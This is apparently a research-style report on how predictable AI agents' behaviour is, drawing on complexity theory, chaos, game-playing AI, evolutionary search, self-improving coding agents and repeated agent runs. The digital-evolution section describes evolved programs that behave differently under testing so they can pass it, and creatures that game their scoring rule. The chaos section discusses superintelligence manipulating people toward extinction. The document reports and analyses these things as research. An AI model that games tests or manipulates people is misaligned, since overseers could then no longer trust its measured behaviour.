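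A system they constructed is a better guide to when coarse prediction is useful. Each cell contains a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows a very simple rule. The whole system is irreducible, but anyone interested only in the digits can predict them easily by ignoring the letters. Similarly, an agent's emails might vary in ways nobody could foresee while its payments followed a simple pattern, such as always paying the deposit the chosen venue asks for.

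Israeli and Goldenfeld argue in a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, that the chance of finding a coarse description approaches certainty as the blocks get larger. This is encouraging for people who want to predict outcomes or kinds of steps, although cellular automata follow one fixed rule everywhere, unlike agents' surroundings. Forecasters also can't choose which features turn out to be predictable. A description of the agent's typical emails may be accurate but omit the one sentence in which the agent calls the company a charity.

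### How hard it is to find a plan

Finding a plan can be extremely hard, even with a complete description of the task. A forecaster therefore may not be able to predict an agent's route by working out the best plan and assuming that the agent will follow it.

In a standard model of planning called STRIPS, a situation is a list of facts that are either true or false, such as "the date is confirmed" and "the deposit is paid". Each action requires some facts and changes others. With only 50 facts, there are 2⁵⁰ possible situations, about a million billion. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Tom Bylander (1994) proved that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, for example with its square or cube, even if the time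 grows exponentially. A fast method for any PSPACE-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE. Bylander also found that only very severe restrictions on the actions and goals make planning reliably easy.

This matters for safety because checking whether the agent can overspend is also a planning problem, with overspending as the goal. To rule it out, a checker must show that no sequence of permitted actions leads to overspending. The agent faces the same difficulty when it looks for the best room. If it can't search every plan, it must use rules of thumb, and a forecaster who knows the task perfectly but doesn't know which ones the agent uses may predict the wrong plan.

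Acting with partial information is harder still. *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon, 1999) proves that when a planner's actions have uncertain effects and it can't see the whole situation, no general procedure can decide whether some plan has a better chance of success than a chosen threshold, such as 90%. The result requires that plans can be of any length. If plans were limited to 50 actions from a fixed list, a planner could in principle evaluate every plan, so the problem would be decidable, though solving it may still take impractically long.

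Bylander's result implies that planning is slow only if PSPACE contains problems that no computer can solve in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe it does, but nobody has proved it. A proof would follow from the better-known conjecture P ≠ NP, which implies that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. That conjecture was still open on 3 December 2026, according to the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. In November, Anthropic released an AI-written proof of an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, but according to Fortnow's post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the proof provides no technique strong enough to prove that the traditional classes of problems differ.

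Other beliefs about hardness have already been disproved. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the time needed to solve 3SAT. In 3SAT, the task is to find true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of short conditions. Aaronson reports that the new method takes time that grows roughly like exp(n/√log n). This is faster than the hypothesis allowed but far slower than polynomial time, so planning problems that include 3SAT as a special case have not become easy.

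All these theorems describe the worst case, and most tasks are very different from it. Fortnow notes that P ≠ NP could be true while existing solvers and neural networks "work just fine on the problems we actually care about". Booking a venue, for example, usually takes a search, some emails, a comparison of prices and a payment. A theorem about the hardest planning problems can't be used to estimate how likely a particular booking is to be one of them.

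Settling for an approximate answer is another way to avoid the worst case, but it doesn't always work. The Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI proved with AI in October 2026, concerns sets of equations of which 99% can be true at once. Finding values that make even 1% of them true is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. This result is also about the hardest sets of equations, so we can infer little from it about whether an agent can find a room that is nearly the cheapest.

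### Chaos and the prediction horizon

Wolfram distinguishes irreducibility from chaos. A chaotic process is hard to predict because the forecaster's information about its starting point is slightly wrong, whereas an irreducible process is hard to predict even with complete information.

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the initial error is ε and the growth rate is λ, the error after time t is about ε × e^(λt). A forecast becomes useless when this error reaches the largest one that the forecaster can tolerate. Solving for t gives the prediction horizon:

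T = (1/λ) × ln(tolerance / initial error)

Suppose λ is 0.5 per day, the initial error is 0.001 and the tolerance is 1. Then T = 2 × ln(1,000), or about 14 days. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately reduces the initial error to 0.000001 and raises T to about 28 days. Another thousandfold improvement adds only about 14 days.

In 2023 AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, published a series on chaos and its consequences for advanced AI. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, wrote that weather simulations become less accurate than historical averages after about ten days. They also noticed that forecasts had been improving linearly, and guessed that exponentially more computing power was being spent on an exponentially harder problem. The formula predicts this pattern.

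Pinball has a much shorter prediction horizon. Heninger (2023) calculated that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk, so an error the size of an atom grows to the size of a disk in 12 bounces. By the same calculation, a player who knows the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre can predict three or four bounces, and a measurement a million times more accurate would add fewer than nine bounces.

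Chaos can leave averages predictable. *Prediction* gives the example of the air in an office, where the paths of the roughly 10²⁵ individual molecules become unpredictable after a few collisions, but the temperature of the room remains easy to forecast. Heninger and Johnson warn, however, that in some chaotic systems the averages themselves drift unpredictably, and that others can settle into one of several quite different patterns depending on how they start.

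The formula fits pinballs and weather better than it fits AI agents, because errors in predicting a booking don't grow at a steady rate. A late reply from a venue may have no effect or change the whole plan. Running the same agent repeatedly gives more direct evidence of how quickly its routes diverge. The formula still explains why better information may improve predictions so little, and it applies directly when a task depends on something chaotic, such as the weather for a picnic that the agent has to plan a month ahead.

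### Chaos and the agent's own plans

Chaotic processes such as the weather also limit what the AI system itself can predict. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies this point to superintelligence. It argues against stories in which an AI system says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice, setting off a chain of events that is too complicated for any human to follow and ends in human extinction. To plan such a chain, the system would have to predict every step, and some steps would depend on chaotic processes that no amount of intelligence can predict.

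The argument compares three games. People already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a superintelligence would have no advantage. In chess, people were far from perfect, and machines now play much better than they do. In pinball, nobody can plan beyond a few bounces, so a machine could do better only by reacting faster or keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table. If many important tasks resemble pinball, a superintelligence's advantage over people would be smaller than we would expect from chess.

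Chaos might limit how well an AI system can predict human behaviour. AI Impacts reports that chaos in neurons typically amplifies errors on a timescale of less than a second, so even a near-perfect copy of a brain would soon stop matching the original in whatever respects are chaotic. An AI system then couldn't test thousands of messages on a simulated person and choose the one with exactly the right effect. But AI Impacts acknowledges that much of what people do is predictable anyway. For example, a venue manager will probably quote the usual price even if some of their neurons are chaotic. A commenter under Heninger and Johnson's essay also objected that ordinary people manipulate one another without simulating brains.

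The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman think that intelligence helps less with long-term goals than with short-term ones. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts replies that the difference could also arise if leaders need other qualities, such as charisma. It accepts that chaos reduces the benefit of extra intelligence, but doubts that this would let people helped by narrow AI systems compete with a superintelligence.

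The post *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the same argument would also imply that humans can't achieve much, since they too have to plan in a chaotic world. Showing that a superintelligence would do little better than humans would require showing that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth finding. Nobody has shown this, and continuing scientific progress is evidence against it.

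Another commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay argues that an AI system could be far more capable than humanity without being able to predict everything. The commenter's example is a system that could imitate ten trillion unusually clever people, each thinking at 100 times human speed.

For predicting an AI's route to a goal, the most important objection to the argument from chaos is that an agent can often control what it can't predict. People who book an indoor venue don't need a forecast of next month's weather. Good pinball players keep the ball where they can control it, and a commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* regards avoiding difficult situations as a normal part of skill. Rapid vibration can even keep a double pendulum upright, although double pendulums are a standard example of chaos. AI Impacts concedes much of this and lists three weaknesses in its own argument: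 it is hard to prove that complicated systems are chaotic, engineers can sometimes remove the chaos or make it irrelevant, and some chaotic systems can be steered.

In the discussion of Heninger and Johnson's essay, one commenter argued that a chaotic system is especially easy to steer because a tiny push at the right moment has a large effect. Others replied that the agent must keep measuring and pushing, since its influence fades into noise once it stops, and that people steering in another direction can cancel its pushes. These objections make the story about the tone of voice implausible, but not a plan in which the agent stays involved and corrects its course.

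An agent that works by correction, like the thermostat, only needs to predict far enough ahead to choose its next few actions, and can then observe again. Forecasting its whole route in advance requires predicting every disturbance and every correction.

Chaos may even make some kinds of steps easier to predict. AI Impacts suggests that any intelligent planner will tend to reduce chaos, because a more predictable world is easier to plan in. So one could expect a competent booking agent to ask for written confirmation, pay a deposit early and prefer venues with fixed prices, without knowing which venue it will choose.

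This kind of correction does not extend to downstream consequences. Once the agent has booked the room, it stops monitoring the restaurant, which turned away a birthday party because of the booking, and it can neither predict nor control any effects that follow.

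## Experiments with game players and simulated worlds

In a game or a simulated world, the designers know the goal exactly because they wrote it, and they can record every step. If the system still reaches the goal in a way that surprises them, the cause can't be a vague request. Sometimes the surprise is a single move by a finished game-playing program. More often, an unexpected strategy or design appears while a program is learning or a search is testing thousands of candidates, and the finished agent then uses it regularly.

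### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, and won four of them. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and the board has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible configurations. One of AlphaGo's neural networks proposed moves, another estimated who would win, and a search algorithm examined possible future moves. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo on thousands of human expert games and then had it play against versions of itself.

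Google's match log *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) records that several of AlphaGo's moves in the second game surprised the expert commentators. The most famous, move 37, had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*. Fan Hui, a professional Go player who had lost to AlphaGo, explains on Google Arts & Culture that this was AlphaGo's own estimate of the chance that a human player would choose the move.

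The figure is therefore a forecast about people. It measures how far AlphaGo's play had moved from human play, but not how hard the move was to predict for someone who could run a copy of the program from the same position. A newly trained AlphaGo might have played differently. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, argues that AlphaGo must have learned the move's value by playing against itself, and that a second AlphaGo might by chance never have tried such moves. Bailey infers this from how training works and did not test it by retraining AlphaGo.

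In the fourth game, Lee played move 78, which DeepMind describes as equally unlikely, and went on to win. Such moves may be less rare than they seem, because a single position can offer many of them. If a position has 200 legal moves that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, there is a 2% chance that the player will choose one of them. Over 100 turns in positions like this, a forecaster would expect to see about two such moves.

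AlphaGo's victory was also a surprise. Google DeepMind writes that AlphaGo beat a world champion a decade before experts thought possible. Someone who relied on those experts in 2016 would have predicted the wrong winner, despite knowing AlphaGo's exact goal. Vingean uncertainty means being more confident that a capable player will succeed than about which moves it will make, and that confidence requires knowing how capable the player is.

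### Teaching grandmasters to find AlphaZero's moves

DeepMind's later program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the best human players could learn to find its moves.

The researchers first had to work out what to teach. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores a tree of possible continuations. They took the continuation it rated best and one it rated worse, and recorded the activity inside its neural network at each position along both. They then looked for a direction v in this activity that met the condition

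v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of numbers describing the network's activity at step t of the better continuation, and z⁻ₜ is the corresponding list for the worse one. A direction that meets the condition represents something at least as strong along the better continuation as along the worse one at every step. The researchers preferred directions that used few of the network's components and called each direction a concept.

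Many of these concepts were useless or already familiar. To find the useful ones, the researchers used each concept's example positions to train an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the same moves as the final version. They removed the 97.6% of concepts for which this training didn't help the earlier version with new examples. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because these could not be described consistently better using AlphaZero's games than using human games.

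Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
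| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster found AlphaZero's solution, so the study is close to a direct test of whether people can predict a stronger player's moves. Together the grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before studying and 47% afterwards. Even world champions with plenty of time to think missed many of AlphaZero's moves. The 25% figure doesn't apply to ordinary chess positions, though, because the researchers had looked for positions where AlphaZero's ideas were unfamiliar.

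The improvement suggests that some of this unpredictability comes from ignorance that people can overcome by studying examples. The evidence is weak, since one player accounts for five of the eleven extra solutions. The grandmasters improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The study had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept and acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves.

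One puzzle shows how a tiny difference can decide a game. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further along the same diagonal, provoking Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then moved it back to the grandmaster's square. The resulting position differed from the grandmaster's only in that one black pawn had advanced a single square. A few moves later, AlphaZero's plan gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. This leaves White better, but White would be lost if the pawn had not advanced.

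The grandmasters learned from examples without a verbal explanation, and there may not be a good one. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human ideas such as control of the centre in its early layers with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which drive its strong play, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%. Ordinary chess ideas may therefore fit only part of such a player's calculation, which limits their use for predicting its moves.

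### A maze in which getting closer doesn't help

Much of the research on surprising routes to a goal comes from evolutionary search, which scores a population of candidate designs, makes altered copies of those with the highest scores, and repeats. People usually score each candidate by how close it comes to the goal, but *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) showed that this can stop the search from reaching the goal.

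They evolved small neural networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze. Each robot had sensors for nearby walls and for the direction of the exit. In one version, a robot's score was a constant minus its distance from the exit when time ran out. In the other, its score ignored the exit and measured how new its final position was:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here x is the robot's final position, the μᵢ are the k nearest final positions of other robots in the current population and an archive of earlier ones, and dist measures the distance between two positions. A robot scores well if it stops where few others have. For comparison, Lehman and Stanley ran a version that assigned scores at random.

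| Maze | Rewarding closeness | Rewarding novelty | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not reported |

In the hard maze, rewarding closeness was no better than giving out scores at random. (A later passage of the paper counts four successes for closeness instead of three, which makes no difference to the comparison.) The search gets stuck as follows:

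1. Most of the first robots wander about. A few drive toward the exit and stop in a dead end, with a wall between them and the exit.
2. These robots are close to the exit in a straight line, so they get the highest scores, and the search makes most of its next robots by altering them.
3. The open way to the exit first leads away from it. A new robot that leaves the dead end and gets partway along this detour stops further from the exit than the robots that stayed behind.
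4. That robot gets a lower score, so the search tends to discard it, although it has made real progress.
5. The population therefore gathers in the dead end. To escape, a single alteration would have to take a robot most of the way round the detour, which almost never happens.

When the search rewards novelty, robots that stop in the dead end soon begin to score badly because many others have stopped there. A robot that gets partway round the detour scores well and has descendants, which score well only if they too stop somewhere new. Eventually one of them reaches the exit.

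The robot that got partway round is a stepping stone, an intermediate result that makes a later one reachable, though the two may look nothing alike. Lehman and Stanley give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people try to pull their fingers out. To escape, people first have to push their fingers further in, which looks like the opposite of progress. In a second experiment, Lehman and Stanley evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot. Rewarding distance favours robots that fall forward as far as possible, which is a poor start for learning to walk. Rewarding novelty also favours new ways of falling, but these soon run out, and then a robot can do something new only by staying upright. Robots with controllers evolved for novelty walked significantly further than those with controllers evolved for distance.

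Stepping stones make routes hard to predict because a forecaster can recognise a stepping stone only by knowing what it leads to. In the hard-maze runs that failed, the robots got steadily closer to the exit, which is what someone who knew the goal and the scoring rule might reasonably have predicted. Lehman and Stanley write that for ambitious goals the stepping stones may be impossible to identify beforehand.

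The outcome was much more predictable than the search. After seeing novelty search solve the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs, a forecaster could be confident that the next run would succeed. But successful runs took an average of 35,109 attempts, with a standard deviation of 30,236, so the forecaster would have little idea when the solution would appear. The search went through a strange series of designs to reach an unsurprising solution, in which the robot typically drove straight through the maze to the exit.

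Lehman and Stanley designed the mazes to have misleading dead ends, so we can't infer from their results how often rewarding progress toward the goal fails on ordinary problems. Novelty search also needs limits on what counts as new. When Lehman and Stanley removed two walls of the hard maze, robots could score well for novelty by driving off in endless new directions outside it, and the success rate fell to 5%.

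### Hide-and-seek

The maze stayed the same while the robots evolved. But when several agents learn together, each agent's new strategy changes the problem the others have to solve. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI studied this with a simulated game of hide-and-seek (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019).

Each round had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, some walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. The seekers had to stay still for the first 40% of the round. After that, the hiders scored +1 at each moment when all of them were out of the seekers' sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers scored the opposite. Agents also lost points for going too far outside the play area, but they earned no points for touching a box or a ramp.

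The agents started by making random moves and improved by trial and error over hundreds of millions of rounds. They developed six strategies in turn:

1. **Running and chasing.** The seekers chased the hiders, who ran away.
2. **Forts.** After about 25 million rounds, the hiders pushed boxes together or against walls and locked them to make a shelter.
3. **Ramps.** After another 75 million rounds, the seekers pushed ramps up to the shelter and jumped in.
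4. **Removing the ramps.** Only 10 million rounds later, the hiders had learned to take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building.
5. **Box surfing.** After 380 million rounds in total, the seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto it and rode it to the shelter.
6. **Locking everything.** The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built the shelter.

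Quanta Magazine reported that the researchers had predicted the chasing and the forts but not the box surfing. They had expected the fourth strategy to be the last. OpenAI wrote that it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies.

Box surfing was possible because the rules let an agent push itself along whether or not it was touching the ground, and a box that it was holding moved with it. An agent standing on a box could therefore grab the box and ride it around. The researchers had written these rules themselves and had complete access to the simulator, but they failed to predict box surfing because they had not worked out everything the rules allowed.

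Someone watching only the scores could have missed some of these changes. Baker and colleagues note that the hiders' score kept falling even after they learned to lock all the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time. The researchers had to track how far the agents moved objects and how many they locked, and these measurements helped only once someone knew which strategies to look for.

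The researchers found that the sequence of stages was fairly robust as long as they randomised the environment during training. With less randomisation, fewer of the strategies appeared, and simpler ones sometimes took their place, such as hiders carrying boxes around as shields. When the researchers varied how much data the agents processed before each update, runs with the two smallest amounts never reached the fourth strategy. Another team could therefore use the published sequence to forecast a similar experiment, but changes that seem merely technical could still make the forecast wrong.

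Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the number of strategies in this world is limited and that the agents would probably not get beyond the sixth. Hide-and-seek would therefore eventually stop being open-ended under the definition based on continuing novelty. But the agents took 270 million rounds to get from the fourth strategy to the fifth, so someone who had stopped watching after 200 million would have wrongly concluded that no new strategies would appear.

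### Surprises from digital evolution

Unexpected behavior like box surfing has a long history. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects first-hand, fact-checked accounts from researchers whose evolving programs behaved in unintended ways or exposed unnoticed bugs.

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them by their average speed over ground, hoping for creatures that could walk or slither. Instead, they evolved tall, rigid bodies and fell over, which moved them quickly for the short time the simulation lasted. An engineer could have predicted this with a little physics, but only after thinking of the possibility.

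In another case, Charles Ofria was studying small computer programs that copy themselves, and wanted to prevent mutations from making them copy faster. The software tested every mutant in a separate test environment and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The copying rate stayed level for a while, then rose again. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. This let them pass the test and then copy themselves quickly in the main environment.

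Ofria changed the test to use the same random inputs as the main environment. This helped, but some programs then evolved to use their speed advantage only part of the time. A program that used it half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could later copy itself faster.

These programs were far too simple to know they were being tested. Only those that survived the test continued to evolve, so the test became part of the environment they adapted to. A forecaster who treated the test as a neutral measurement would have predicted that copying rates would stay level, which was true only at first.

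### Language models that search for better programs

In the past few years, researchers have replaced the random mutations of evolutionary search with changes written by language models. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) applied this to coding agents that modify themselves by rewriting the software around a fixed language model.

The process began with one simple agent. At each of 80 steps, the system selected an agent from an archive. That agent studied records of its own test results, then proposed and wrote an improvement to its own code. If the new agent could still edit code, it joined the archive. The system favoured agents with high scores and few descendants, but any agent in the archive could be selected. This is a compromise between the two maze searches, since it rewards progress without discarding designs that look worse.

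The best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, compared with 20% for the original. Two of its ancestors, at steps 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, but their descendants later outperformed all earlier agents. When the researchers removed the archive, the system always modified the latest working version and did worse, because one bad change made later improvements harder.

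The two drops that look like stepping stones may be partly noise, because the system tested many agents on only 60 problems. An agent that solves 40% of problems overall would usually score between about 28% and 52% on a random set of that size. The comparison without the archive is better evidence that keeping weaker designs helps. One run took about two weeks, so measuring how much the route varies between runs would take a long time.

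The kinds of improvement were easier to predict than the route to them. The agents learned to view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file, make several attempts at a problem, and use another model to choose the best attempt. Engineers would recognise all of these ideas and could have guessed some of them in advance. But Zhang and colleagues found that different ways of implementing the same idea could perform very differently, so guessing the kind of improvement correctly would not have been enough to predict its effect.

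*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about the steps because it is based on full records of 121 runs. The runs used four search systems and five language models on 16 problems in mathematics and competitive programming, with 100 steps each. The median line of descent from the starting program to the best one was only six programs deep on the mathematical problems and four on the programming problems. Most of the remaining effort went into branches that contributed nothing to the final result. About 30% of the lines of code the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

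The researchers also went back to points where a run had made a breakthrough and gave the language model the same prompt ten more times. It almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs often recovered much of the improvement in score. The exact program was therefore practically unpredictable, even with all the information available at the moment of discovery.

A high score can still be a poor predictor of the outcome people care about. On one programming problem, two of the search systems improved their scores on the public tests. On the hidden tests that decide the ranking, one gained 1,606 rating points and the other lost 1,610.

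*LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (2026) reports searches of 100 steps in several planning domains. In every domain, most of the improvement came within the first five steps, but the best program appeared at step 9 in one domain and between steps 50 and 99 in the others. After watching the first five steps, someone could have forecast roughly how good the result would be, but not when the search would find its best program.

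*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) found that runs with frequent small improvements did better than runs with rare, large breakthroughs and long periods without progress. The frequency of improvement explained about twice as much of the variation in results as the model's ability to solve the problem on its first attempt. Someone watching a run can use this frequency to help predict its success, but not to identify which improvement will come next.

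It is also hard to tell which early results will matter. According to *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), many promising directions that self-improving systems discover early never contribute to later progress, because separate lines of descent don't share what they find. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, notes that a useful line of descent need not improve at every generation, and that many of these systems use fixed rules for searching and for accepting changes. People can therefore predict how such a system will choose among candidates, even when they can't predict what the candidates will be.

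### What simulated worlds cannot show

The rules of these worlds stay fixed during an experiment, so box surfing was possible from the first round of hide-and-seek, and anyone with enough computing power could have found it by running the game. Once researchers discover such a strategy, they can expect to see it again or change the simulator to prevent it. By contrast, an agent booking a venue deals with people who can change their prices, policies and decisions, partly in response to what the agent does. A strategy that worked in a thousand earlier bookings may therefore fail in the next one, and new strategies that no earlier run could have revealed may become possible.

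Agents can also make far more attempts in simulation. The hide-and-seek agents played 380 million rounds before they discovered box surfing, while an office manager's agent has a single booking to make. An agent that makes a few dozen attempts in the real world has far fewer chances to find a bizarre strategy by trial and error, so some of these surprises are less likely in ordinary use, unless the agent has already learned the strategy in training. But the office manager also can't rerun the task many times under the same conditions to find out what the agent might do.

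Published experiments exaggerate how often systems reach their goals in surprising ways, although nobody knows by how much. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* collects cases that surprised researchers, and nobody collected the experiments that went as expected. Lehman and Stanley reported all their runs, but they used mazes designed to mislead the search.

Most of these studies also rely on what the designers remember expecting. Schut and colleagues are an exception, because the grandmasters had to choose a move before they saw AlphaZero's. To measure how often designers fail to foresee a system's route to its goal, researchers would need to record their predictions before running a whole set of experiments and publish every result, including the unsurprising ones.

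## Experiments that run the same AI agent many times

An office manager who watches an agent book a venue once can't tell whether that run was typical. Researchers can find out by giving an agent the same task ten or a hundred times, or by restarting it from a chosen point in a recorded run.

### Why two runs diverge

One cause of variation between runs is random sampling. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks each one. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same request should produce the same text every time.

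In theory, a language model at temperature 0 should always give the same answer to the same prompt, but in practice its answers can vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines, describes a test in which engineers asked a model 1,000 times at temperature 0 to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman. They got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

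Rounding can make a model give different answers to the same prompt, because the rounded result of a sum can depend on the order in which a computer adds the numbers. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 disappears when it rounds the sum. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds numbers. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can decide between them. One person's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment.

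Engineers can remove this source of variation. When Thinking Machines fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test, fixing the order increased the time for a batch of requests from 26 seconds to 42. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that calculating with more precise numbers also greatly reduces the divergence.

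Even with exact arithmetic, two runs are identical only if the agent receives the same information in both. A website may time out in one run and load in the other. Vague instructions add variation because the agent can interpret them differently each time. According to *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), clarifying the instructions makes agents more reliable, but they may still follow different plans from one run to the next.

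Small differences between runs can grow because, before each step, the model reads the request, everything it has written so far and every result it has received. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives an example of an agent asked to add a feature to Django, a program for building websites. Two runs at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place. The second searched a whole folder, found the right place and completed the task.

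Bjarnason and colleagues call this a butterfly effect. The example suggests that the wording caused the failure but doesn't prove it, since later differences could have mattered more. To test this, someone would have to restart the agent many times from each wording and compare the success rates.

### How much routes and outcomes vary

The Django example comes from a set of 60,000 runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, who tested three models on 500 tasks that involve fixing faults in real software. They ran each model with two versions of the surrounding software and at two temperatures, and repeated each of these 12 combinations ten times on every task. Two runs of the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of the text. For a model called DeepSWE-preview, the median point of divergence was the fifth token at its normal temperature and the 56th at temperature 0.

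Outcomes varied much less. The table compares DeepSWE-preview with Devstral-2, a stronger model, using different surrounding software. The last row follows from the two above it.

| | DeepSWE-preview | Devstral-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average success in one run | 34.4% | 63.5% |
| Tasks solved at least once in five runs | 52.9% | 76.2% |
| Tasks solved in all five runs | 15.5% | 49.1% |
| Tasks with mixed results | 37.4% | 27.1% |

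For roughly two-thirds of the tasks, the five runs either all succeeded or all failed, even though their texts diverged almost immediately. If DeepSWE-preview had the same 34.4% chance of success on every task, it would have solved only 0.5% of them five times in a row. It solved 15.5%, because its chance of success varied widely from task to task. A forecaster who has seen earlier runs of a task can therefore predict whether the next run will succeed much better than one who knows only the average success rate.

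The total score varied even less. Across ten repetitions of all 500 tasks, DeepSWE-preview with the other surrounding software solved between 28.8% and 32.4%. For all 12 combinations, the best and worst repetitions differed by 2.2 to 6 percentage points. That variation is small enough for a rough forecast, but large enough to obscure whether a new model is two points better than an old one. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting an improvement that small typically takes about nine repetitions per agent.

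Turning off random sampling (temperature 0) did not make the scores steadier, and it sometimes lowered them. DeepSWE-preview's average success rate, for example, fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

Longer and more complicated tasks seem to produce more variation. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tested agents on real business software and found the largest differences between runs on tasks that involved several applications. It attributes this to each extra decision giving an early difference another chance to grow. Two models had the same best score, 0.80, but one could not reproduce it reliably. Rabanser and colleagues found that the amount of computing an agent used also varied a lot, especially on general-assistant tasks. An office manager might therefore be able to predict that the agent will find a room, but not how much computing it will use.

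### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Suppose an agent always books ten seats too few. An office manager who has noticed this can ask for 50 seats to get 40. If the agent instead books ten too few half the time and ten too many the other half, its errors are just as large, but the manager can't correct for them in advance.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated these two kinds of error with a standard formula:

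error = bias² + variance

Bias is the difference between the agent's average result and the correct result, and variance measures how much its results scatter around their average. The first booking agent has a bias of 10 seats and no variance, so its error is 10 squared, or 100. The second has no bias and a variance of 100. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by error, which is 0% for the first agent and 100% for the second.

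Researchers gave models multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, software bugs to fix, and questions about AI safety. They generally collected at least 30 answers to each question. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, all of which are well behind the best models of late 2026. On tasks where models reasoned for longer or took more actions, a larger share of their error came from inconsistency between attempts.

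To check whether hard tasks simply take longer and also produce erratic answers, the researchers split the answers to each question into a longer half and a shorter half. The longer half was more incoherent, although its success rate was about the same. But when they told the models to reason for longer, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning is therefore a useful warning that the result is unreliable, but the experiments don't show that the length causes the unreliability. An agent may write more because it has already run into difficulty.

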